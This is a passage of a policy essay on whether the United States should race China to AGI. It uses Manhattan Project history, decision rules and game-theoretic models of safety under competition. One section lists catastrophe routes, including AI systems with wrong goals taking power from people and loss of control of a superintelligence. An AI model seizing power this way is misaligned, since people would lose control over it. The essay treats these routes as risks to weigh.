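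The best evidence of such a response concerns chips. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly, according to Transformer, out of worry that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. China then sped up its efforts to make them itself. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In the summer of 2025, when Washington was planning to let Nvidia sell some chips to China again, Beijing summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the chips, which Nvidia denied. UTS (2025) interpreted the summons as a sign of a harder push for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around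 Taiwan.

An American official could easily misread the Chinese chip program. Suppose, again with invented figures, that he thinks it 30% likely that China is racing for AGI, and then learns that it is spending enormous sums on chip factories. He expects to see such spending 90% of the time if China is racing and 20% if it is not. By the formula used earlier for failed searches, his estimate rises to 66%. But he has forgotten that his own government cut off China's supply of chips. Almost any country would respond to that by building factories, so the 20% should be more like 85%, and his estimate should rise only to 31%. Nearly all of the rise to 66% comes from treating a reaction to American policy as unprompted.

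American progress can mislead in a similar way. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that models could get much better by reasoning at length before they answered. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this to argue that a leader who speeds up may cause competitors to speed up too. Someone who saw only the narrow gap might conclude that China had been racing to build AGI from the start.

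There is much less evidence on how Chinese people received the AI Action Plan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released the plan in July 2025. In one discussion there, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening statement, that the United States was in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, passed on by a critic of the race narrative, but it suggests that a foreign statement could shift a domestic argument without changing anyone's mind about AI, because people who want restraint could no longer promise that the other side would show any.

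China's official response at the same conference was milder. Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China that September, saw strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks. Beijing did not answer the American declaration with one of its own, though a government might offer cooperation in public while preparing to race.

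So far, the spiral has produced something close to a crash program for chips but no visible one for AGI. Chinese officials have paid more attention to superintelligence in 2026. American rhetoric may be one reason, but AI models have also improved enormously, which would have caught Beijing's attention anyway.

If China started a crash program for AGI in 2027, Altman's claim from 2017 would look prophetic, but it would have been false for ten years, during which American policy might have helped to bring the program about. The best way to tell a good forecast from a self-fulfilling one is to check the dates. If Chinese money and orders came before the American measures, those measures cannot have caused them. If they came afterwards, and Chinese officials cited the American measures to justify them, the original warning deserves much less credit. Checking is easier if the people who make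 such claims write down their evidence at the time.

### Germany did not respond, but the Soviet Union did

The Germans barely noticed the Manhattan Project and never reacted to it, so the belief in a German race did not make itself true. Secrecy, honest caution and the interests of people already working on the bomb helped sustain the belief until captured German papers ended it. The Americans had no peacetime debate about regulation that the race could have cut short.

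After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet project into a crash program. He would probably have wanted a bomb eventually, but the American success made it urgent. Four years later, the United States had the nuclear rival it had once imagined in Germany. An American looking back from 1950 could easily have concluded that the country had been right to race, even though the Soviet Union had not been racing when the American project began.

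China's position is more like the Soviet Union's. It can read American plans on the White House website, test American models, and feel the effect of the chip controls directly. Groves could be wrong about Germany without changing what Germany did, because he kept quiet. When American officials announce a race with China, they can change what China does even if they are wrong about it, so the German case understates the harm that a mistaken belief could do today.

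### When the people raising the alarm are right

People who benefit from a belief can still be right. The physicists who warned Roosevelt in 1939 also wanted support for their research, but they were right that an atomic bomb was possible. Some people who believe in an AI race have no obvious stake in that belief. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), for example, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if so, the story's origin does not settle whether it is true. The Chinese government would also benefit if Americans believed China was not racing.

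China's ambitions are also older than much of the American rhetoric. Its 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer itself dates American fears of losing to the months after that. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety, but they accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goals. This is good evidence against the view that American companies invented the competition. It is weaker evidence that China has a crash program for AGI, because the 2017 plan covered the whole of AI and its deadline was 13 years away.

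A third reply is that the race narrative cannot serve just one lobby, because companies use it to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed with him at the same event, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted the rest of the world to build on American technology.

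This counts against the idea of a coordinated campaign. It also limits how much the narrative can explain, since government policy has changed direction while the talk of a race has stayed the same. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, thinks that some people on both sides do see a race but that it does not drive most American policy. But the disagreement over chips does not test whether China is racing. Nvidia and Anthropic dispute how the United States should win, and neither has much to gain by asking whether China is in the same race.

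## Weighing the two possible mistakes

A government with a secretive rival can make two mistakes. It can race a rival that is not racing, as the Americans did from 1942, or it can hold back while the rival develops the technology first. It rarely has enough evidence to rule out either mistake. How sure it needs to be that the rival is racing before it races too depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

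### A rule for when racing pays

A simple rule needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the rival is racing.
- *a* is the extra risk of catastrophe from our own haste.
- *b* is how much our racing would cut a racing rival's chance of winning. If that chance would fall from 70% to 20%, *b* is 0.5.
- *v* is how bad the rival's win would be, as a share of a catastrophe. At 1, it would be just as bad.

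This section follows *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) in calling an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad.

Haste costs *a* whatever the rival is doing, but racing brings a benefit only if the rival is racing too. Racing therefore pays if

*p* × *b* × *v* > *a*

Suppose *a* is 0.05 and both *b* and *v* are 0.5. A government then loses 0.05 by racing when its rival is idle. It loses 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, four times as much, by holding back when its rival is racing. With these values, it should race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 20%, so it could be right to race even if it thinks its rival is probably idle.

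But racing may also provoke an idle rival into starting a program. Suppose the chance of this is 0.6, and that the rival's program would add 0.1 to the risk. Racing against an idle rival then adds 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.11 to the risk, and the threshold rises to 0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.20), or about 35%.

All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure *a* or *v*. They are mainly useful for seeing which disagreements matter most.

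| Case | *a* | *b* | *v* | Race if *p* is above | With provocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Rival's win as bad as a catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Haste three times as dangerous | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 68% |
| Racing hardly affects who wins | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Never | Never |
| Closer to 1940 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% | – |

A Chinese state crash program for AGI looks unlikely as of December 2026, but people use "unlikely" for both a 10% chance and a 30% chance. With the starting values, an official who puts the chance at 10% should hold back. An official who puts it at 30% should race if he expects no Chinese response and hold back if he expects one.

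The rule assumes that a rival that isn't racing cannot win. That was true of the atomic bomb, which no country could build without enormous factories. It is less true of AI, because Chinese companies are only months behind and could reach AGI without any order from Beijing if American companies stopped work. The rule would understate the danger for a government that stopped altogether, so holding back has to mean developing AI at an ordinary commercial pace with proper precautions.

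### Why the scientists of 1939 may have been right

The émigré physicists feared that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs, so a *v* of 1 seems fair. The danger from haste was small by comparison. Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the team showed this was improbable, but some of the physicists stayed worried until the first test.

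When *a* is 0.01, the threshold is only 2%. Nobody in 1939 could sensibly have put the chance of a German bomb project below 2%. So the physicists could have been right to start, even though Germany never launched a crash program. They also had little reason to worry about provoking such a program, as long as they kept their own work secret.

An *a* of 0.01 leaves out the nuclear arms race that followed, which the physicists could have foreseen at least vaguely. If they had added five percentage points for a later nuclear war, the threshold would have been 12%. They could still have justified starting, but less easily.

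By 1944, *b* had fallen, because the Americans were so far ahead that slowing down would hardly have improved Germany's chances. If *b* was down to 0.05, the threshold had risen from 2% to 20%. In the earlier example of failed searches, an official who started at 50% was still at 4% after two empty searches, or at 11% if he allowed for perfect concealment. Both figures are above the old threshold but below the new one, so the same rule would no longer have supported Groves's refusal to relax. Groves kept asking what Germany was doing, but he could have learned enough to change course by asking how much difference American speed still made.

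For AI, *a* is probably much larger than it was for the bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control.

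They argue that these dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one danger has little reason to dismiss the others. If haste added one percentage point to the probability of each danger, and the dangers were independent, *a* would be about 5%. Teller's colleagues could calculate how a hot gas would behave, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

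Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but they think that certainty is implausible. Under the rule above, a government needs to be nearly certain only if *a* is almost as large as *b* × *v*. With the starting values, *a* is a fifth of *b* × *v*. Their conclusion therefore depends on haste being very dangerous, or on a rival's win being much less bad than supporters of racing fear.

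### Whether it helps to know how close the rival is

Governments choose how many precautions to take, but the rule treats the danger from haste as a fixed number. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has an ability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

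A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds, and 0 after any disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore serves much the same purpose as *v*.

Armstrong and his colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose when all the others were also choosing what was best for themselves. The result depends on what the teams know (in each case, safety cannot go above 1):

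- If teams know nobody's ability, even their own, each chooses a safety of maximum ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams).
- If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses its ability ÷ (enmity × (number of teams − 1) + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team ÷ enmity.

For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Maximum ability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own ability | Teams know both abilities |
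|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their own ability or their rivals', because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them and so cut fewer. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams also know their rivals' ability, even a very able leader will cut corners if it sees someone close behind. Better information about a rival can therefore raise the danger, though at lower enmity it can also reduce it, as in the last row.

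Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With a maximum ability of 1, an enmity of 1 and no information, five teams have an 80% chance of disaster, compared with 50% for two. This is one argument for a national project, which could merge several competing American labs. But the model treats all teams as equally hostile, and two labs in San Francisco would probably mind each other's success less than Beijing's.

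In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors added luck. In their version, with two countries, a country's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores and *m* is how decisive the race is. When *m* is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. When *m* is 20, the same lead gives 88%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small saving on safety buys a much better chance of winning.

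They also found that sharing information about both sides' abilities is more dangerous than keeping it private only when races are highly decisive, which in their main example means an *m* above about 6. Below that, sharing is safer, because a country that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

They think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew what a given effort would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and governments could tell what their spending would achieve. They also match four historical cases to the model, including the missile gap, but there is only one case for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information, so the cases illustrate the model without testing it.

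Neither model can represent the Allies' mistake about Germany, because every team in them is already racing and the only uncertainty is about ability. Emery-Xu and his colleagues suggest that later models could let countries stay out of the race. This work does not show that the Allies were better off not knowing about Germany. Even in the model, a leader who learns that it is far ahead can take every precaution without losing the race.

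AI is closer to the dangerous case. Public benchmarks show both governments that they are months apart. If leaders also believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive, accurate measurements could make them more reckless.

They also found that both countries spend less on safety when the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too, since each pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This result fits AI well because American and Chinese companies both test and release powerful models, so either could cause an accident long before anyone wins.

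### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Like people who favor a race, they assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They then describe three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

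The first danger is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack American data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, none of them good:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely at the scale required.
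- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

Spies don't solve the problem. If they can steal the American work, China keeps up. If they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

A country that gets past this danger could still lose control of its own system. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden jump in ability could give one country a decisive lead, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to learn to control the system.

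Even a perfectly controlled AI system would concentrate power. The few people in charge of it could use it against their own country's institutions, and a hurried, secret project would make that easier. An American victory might then destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival will race is above 8/9, or about 89%. The example is a more extreme version of the earlier security dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

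Their premise about well-informed governments is doubtful. In 1942 German and American officials knew much the same physics but judged it very differently. Beijing's plans also don't suggest that it regards AGI as militarily decisive. If it doesn't, China is unlikely to attack, but the United States also has less reason to hurry, so the argument against racing now still holds. That argument is less convincing to someone who expects Beijing to change its mind in two years and wants the United States to have a head start by then.

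Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States would lightly attack another nuclear power. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving very quickly.

The premise about military advantage is harder to test. If a lead in AI turns out to be worth less than people fear, the danger of an attack falls, but so does *v*, which weakens the case for racing. So Katzke and Futerman have good reason to say that supporters of a race cannot assume an enormous prize and ignore the dangers that come with it.

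However, they mostly compare racing with restraint on both sides. A government that doubts its rival's restraint has to compare racing with holding back alone, and one of their own examples of that choice favors racing. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, with results just as bad. They accept that a government concerned with its own survival would build it.

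In the rule above, *a* is 0.1, the chance of a Chinese project is 0.2, and *b* and *v* are both 1, so racing is the better choice by a wide margin. This assumes that building first would remove all of the danger from a Chinese project. If it removed only half, the benefit would also be 0.1 and the two choices would be equal.

Katzke and Futerman contrast this government with Arthur Compton, who said after the war that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with him should set *v* well below 1 whenever the catastrophe is extinction. Compton had urged a faster bomb project in 1942, which is consistent with his later statement if he thought the risk of burning the atmosphere was tiny.

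Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty with enough inspection for each side to trust the other. Under their lopsided payoffs, a country needs to be only 11% confident that its rival is holding back before it holds back too, so even poor inspection would be enough. It would need to be 67% confident under the milder payoffs in the earlier example of a security dilemma. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need the largest data centers. That seems optimistic, given how hard it is to tell from outside what a data center is for. They also say that verification would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

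### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing is that it could make AI safer. In Situational Awareness, he says the greatest danger is a close race during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Both sides would have to abandon caution for fear of the other finishing first. A country with a comfortable lead, however, could "cash in" part of that lead to work on alignment.

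If he is right, *a* could be negative. Racing early would then reduce the total risk by leaving more time for safety at the end, and it would be worthwhile even if China was almost certainly idle, although provocation could still reverse that. Much of the dispute over racing is about whether a race would produce a lead and whether someone would then use that lead to spend more time on safety.

Armstrong's model partly supports this argument, because the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. But in the model, teams receive their abilities at the start and cannot increase them. A country that gained its lead by skipping precautions would already have taken the risks that the lead was supposed to prevent. Aschenbrenner's argument works better for a lead gained in other ways, such as having more chips or protecting American research from spies.

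A larger lead might also make the rival more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when countries deploy risky technologies, a weak or moderately hostile follower waits to deploy until it has caught up, but a capable and very hostile one may risk deploying an unsafe system to gain an advantage. China is a capable follower, so a lead that Beijing saw as permanent or threatening might be less safe than a smaller one.

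Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present another argument for it. Alignment researchers need advanced models to study, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. They may also come to rely on AI systems to help with their research. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety research, and haste would add less risk than it seems to. This is a good argument against stopping altogether, but it supports a race only if the racing countries would still give safety researchers enough staff, computing power and time to act on what they found.

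Supporters also point to the harm of an authoritarian win. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could conquer the world and keep total control at home. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to obey, but a dictator with capable and obedient machines would not depend on them. Such a regime might last indefinitely, in which case a *v* of 0.5 is too low.

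*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues for a high *v* for a different reason. It accepts that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might give most people reasonable lives, but argues that the system of government, not Chinese values, would stop the moral progress that freer societies make. In a civilization spread across the universe, that loss could be astronomical.

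With *v* at 1 and the other starting values unchanged, racing is the better choice if the chance of a Chinese crash program is above 10%, or above 20% if provocation is counted. Someone who put that chance at 25% would have a serious case for racing, even though he thought China probably had no such program.

But *v* has to measure how much worse a Chinese win would be than an American one. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a catastrophe is worth 0, a Chinese win 20 and an American win 80. Then *v* is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Rendall and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, warn that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. If that risk lowers the value of an American win to 50, *v* falls to 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. A person can think the Chinese government is much worse than the American one and still doubt that any small group should have such power.

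Rendall and colleagues also question how Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. It would then have to accept American safety terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without intolerable losses. The American government would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety, because the lead would not reduce *a* otherwise. Trump's answer to Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that the government might not be willing.

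### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States won the race to build an atomic bomb and was the only country that had one from July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949. That lead was several times longer than any current estimate of a lead in AI. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks supporters of an AI race what they would do with a lead of a year or two before China caught up. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany had no real rival project.

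The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much. It gave the United States far less control over the Soviet Union. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by air and negotiated an end to the blockade. American bombs may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have launched one.

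These results were modest partly because the monopoly was weaker than it sounded. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. A superintelligence might give its owner much more power than the monopoly gave the United States.

The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead to negotiate a safety agreement. The United States proposed in June 1946 that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. The American lead was part of the problem, because the proposal would have stopped Soviet work while the United States still had its weapons and knew how to make more. China could object to an American plan for superintelligence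 on the same grounds.

The United States could have tried to keep its nuclear monopoly by force. The mathematician John von Neumann favored a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own arsenal. Gwern calls this a workable plan for keeping nuclear supremacy, at least in theory, but says it was never going to happen. A democracy might be just as unwilling to attack China to preserve a lead in AI. If so, its rivals would eventually catch up, and its lead would matter only for what it had done in the meantime.

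American officials also expected the monopoly to last about four years longer than it did. Emery-Xu and his colleagues cite an estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet program by a year or two, so without spies the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. An American government that planned to use the last months of an AI lead for safety work could likewise misjudge when the lead would end, and lose it before that work began.

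A defender of the Manhattan Project could reply that its main benefit was preventing another country from having a monopoly on the bomb. Four years in which only Stalin had the bomb might have gone far worse for Western Europe than the four years of American monopoly. This is the best historical argument for building the bomb first, and it doesn't depend on a German threat. But the Soviet Union had only a small project until Hiroshima, and it would probably have needed longer without the American example and American secrets, so the race may have done more to hasten a Soviet bomb than to prevent a Soviet monopoly.

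The monopoly provides little evidence that a lead makes a technology safer. One important safety measure, the permissive action link, came later and spread through cooperation. These devices make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It did this because an accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. They propose sharing solutions to AI alignment for the same reason. An American government could do that without first finding out whether China was racing, though it would have to check that the research did not also help China build more powerful systems.

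## Scientists who urged a race and later regretted it

Opponents of an AI race often quote people who helped to start the nuclear one. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* cites Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard, Joseph Rotblat and Daniel Ellsberg in its case against an AI race. All four had regrets, but not all for the same reason. Einstein and Ellsberg had been wrong about the rival. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he knew that Germany had no bomb, but colleagues who had also joined because they feared one stayed. Szilard lost any say over how the government used the weapon he had asked it to build. Someone who urges a race with China could repeat one of these mistakes while avoiding the others.

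### Being wrong about the rival

In July 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner drove to Einstein's summer house on Long Island to ask for his help. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard helped Einstein draft the letter to Roosevelt over the next two weeks, and an intermediary delivered it that October. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the money was slow to arrive. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes Szilard's response as political blackmail. In the spring of 1940 he drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a uranium chain reaction could work unless the funds came through. The funds arrived soon afterward.

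That July, army intelligence denied Einstein a security clearance because of his left-wing politics, and the project's scientists could not consult him. He therefore could not follow what the Allies were learning about Germany.

In 1947 Einstein told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing", according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1954, a few months before his death, he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life. Pauling wrote a note of the remark outside Einstein's house. Madan's *Einstein's mistake* includes the rest of the note, in which Einstein added that "there was some justification" because the Germans might have made such bombs.

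Einstein was describing what he believed in 1939 in both remarks, and he never claimed that he could have known better at the time. People can regret a decision that was sensible when they made it. He may also have blamed himself for too much, since Roosevelt took two more years to approve a serious program. After the war Einstein worked with Szilard on the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, and in 1955 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto for nuclear disarmament.

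Daniel Ellsberg had access to secret intelligence but was still wrong about the arms race. He joined RAND, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force, in the late 1950s, when American officials feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he writes that highly classified information gave him "what seemed good reason to believe" that the country was in a desperate race with a totalitarian opponent. Although he had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, he worked 70 hours a week at RAND on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. He and another young analyst didn't join the generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

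RAND's analysts challenged one another freely. When Ellsberg first ventured an opinion, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg was delighted to have found people who argued that way. But they argued about strategy, while relying on the same secret estimates of the Soviet threat. In 1961 a new estimate showed that there was no missile gap, which invalidated nearly all the classified studies Ellsberg had read or worked on. He saw that it also cast doubt on the belief that Soviet leaders were planning world conquest, since they could have built many more missiles in the previous three years and had chosen not to. He concluded that his fear "was based on illusion".

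In October 1961, Daniel Ellsberg helped shape a speech in which the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, let Moscow know that Washington knew it had exaggerated its missile strength. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, so he could easily have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. The American missile build-up continued. Ellsberg later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. He came to regard his part in the missile race as a grave mistake.

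### Carrying on after the reason had gone

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos. In a 1985 essay, which Miller (2005) excerpts, he wrote that he had convinced himself only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using an atomic bomb. He never intended the Allies to drop theirs, "not even against the Germans".

Rotblat began to have doubts soon after he arrived in early 1944. He saw that the bomb required an enormous effort, even from a country whose industry the war had barely touched, and thought Hitler could hardly build one in time. But he worried, as Groves did, that the Germans might have found a shortcut, so he kept working. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him about an intelligence report that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave a few days later, and he left in December.

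Security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in The New York Review of Books. Rotblat agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family in Europe, so his colleagues never heard the argument that might have made some of them reconsider. The officials also had a thick file that made him out to be a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009).

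Historians question how much principle had to do with Rotblat's departure. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks he was partly pushed out. Rotblat's wife was stuck in occupied Poland, and he had refused to take British or American citizenship. In December 1944, French scientists attached to the project wanted to go home and see their old chief, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves, and Chadwick could calm him by removing everyone on the British team who wasn't British. Rotblat had cautioned that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that were not unimportant.

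Some accounts say Rotblat left because of a remark by General Groves. According to Rotblat, Groves said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. But Groves's biographer Stan Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months. Rotblat told Bernstein that the remark had shocked him but that he left because of the news about Germany. Brown's evidence doesn't contradict this, because Rotblat may have wanted to leave at a time when Chadwick was also glad to lose him.

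Rotblat spent much of his later life bringing scientists from both sides of the Cold War together at the Pugwash Conferences, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He wrote that scientists "have a great deal to answer for". In his essay he described why others had stayed at Los Alamos. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

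Richard Feynman, one of the youngest physicists at Los Alamos, was harder on himself in a 1981 BBC interview. He had joined because of the danger from Germany, but when Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to ask why he was still working on the bomb. He called this failure to reconsider immoral. Better intelligence would not have helped him, since he already knew that Germany had lost.

### Losing a say over how the bomb was used

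Szilard had worried about atomic weapons for longer than almost anyone. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he recalls thinking of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in 1933. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Germany then gave him a reason to want the research done quickly. He, Wigner and Edward Teller also hoped that such a terrible weapon would force countries to put their armed forces under a common authority. When Fermi's reactor first worked in December 1942, Szilard shook his hand and told him it would go down as a black day in history.

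As Germany retreated, many of the project's scientists began to fear a postwar arms race more than a German bomb (Byers, 2002). In March 1945 Szilard drafted another letter from Einstein to Roosevelt, this time about controlling atomic weapons after the war, but Roosevelt died before he saw it.

Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory, including Wigner, then petitioned Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), they wrote that the danger of an atomic attack on America had ended with Germany's defeat. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility himself. They did not ask him to end the project, and they accepted that he might be forced to use the bomb.

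Szilard (1945) admitted in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that the chance of influencing events might be small. He thought the scientists had to speak anyway because the public did not know it had a choice. He noted that many of the scientists blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent under Hitler, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by protesting. In Berlin in the early 1930s, he had watched people decide not to object because they thought it would do no good and they would lose their influence.

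Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw Szilard's petition before Hiroshima. On two postwar lists, officials sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who publishes the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Groves did not change his mind. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, reported that he and Szilard still disagreed about whether it had been right to use the bomb.

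In a 1960 interview Szilard criticized the use of the bomb and the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender. He thought that by bombing Hiroshima the United States had lost the moral argument it might have used to get rid of atomic weapons after the war. He conceded that leaving the bomb untested would probably not have gained much time, because he had since learned that the Soviets already knew about the American work. He said he had believed before the war that the American government was to some extent different from others, but he now called that belief an illusion.

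Wellerstein argues that the project's aim changed more than the scientists did. They had supported a deterrent against Germany, but by 1945 the government had a weapon for a first strike on Japan, which had no atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Szilard could therefore support the project in 1939 and oppose a first strike on Japan in 1945 without having changed his mind.

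This is a good defense of Szilard and Rotblat, though not of Einstein or Ellsberg, who had misjudged the rival. But the government may never have shared the scientists' aim. Wellerstein mentions some signs that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if one had been ready in early 1945. Even in the 1939 letter, Einstein and Szilard described how a single bomb, carried by boat, could destroy a whole port. Many of the scientists assumed the bomb was for deterrence, though no one had promised them that.

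### Who has changed position on racing China

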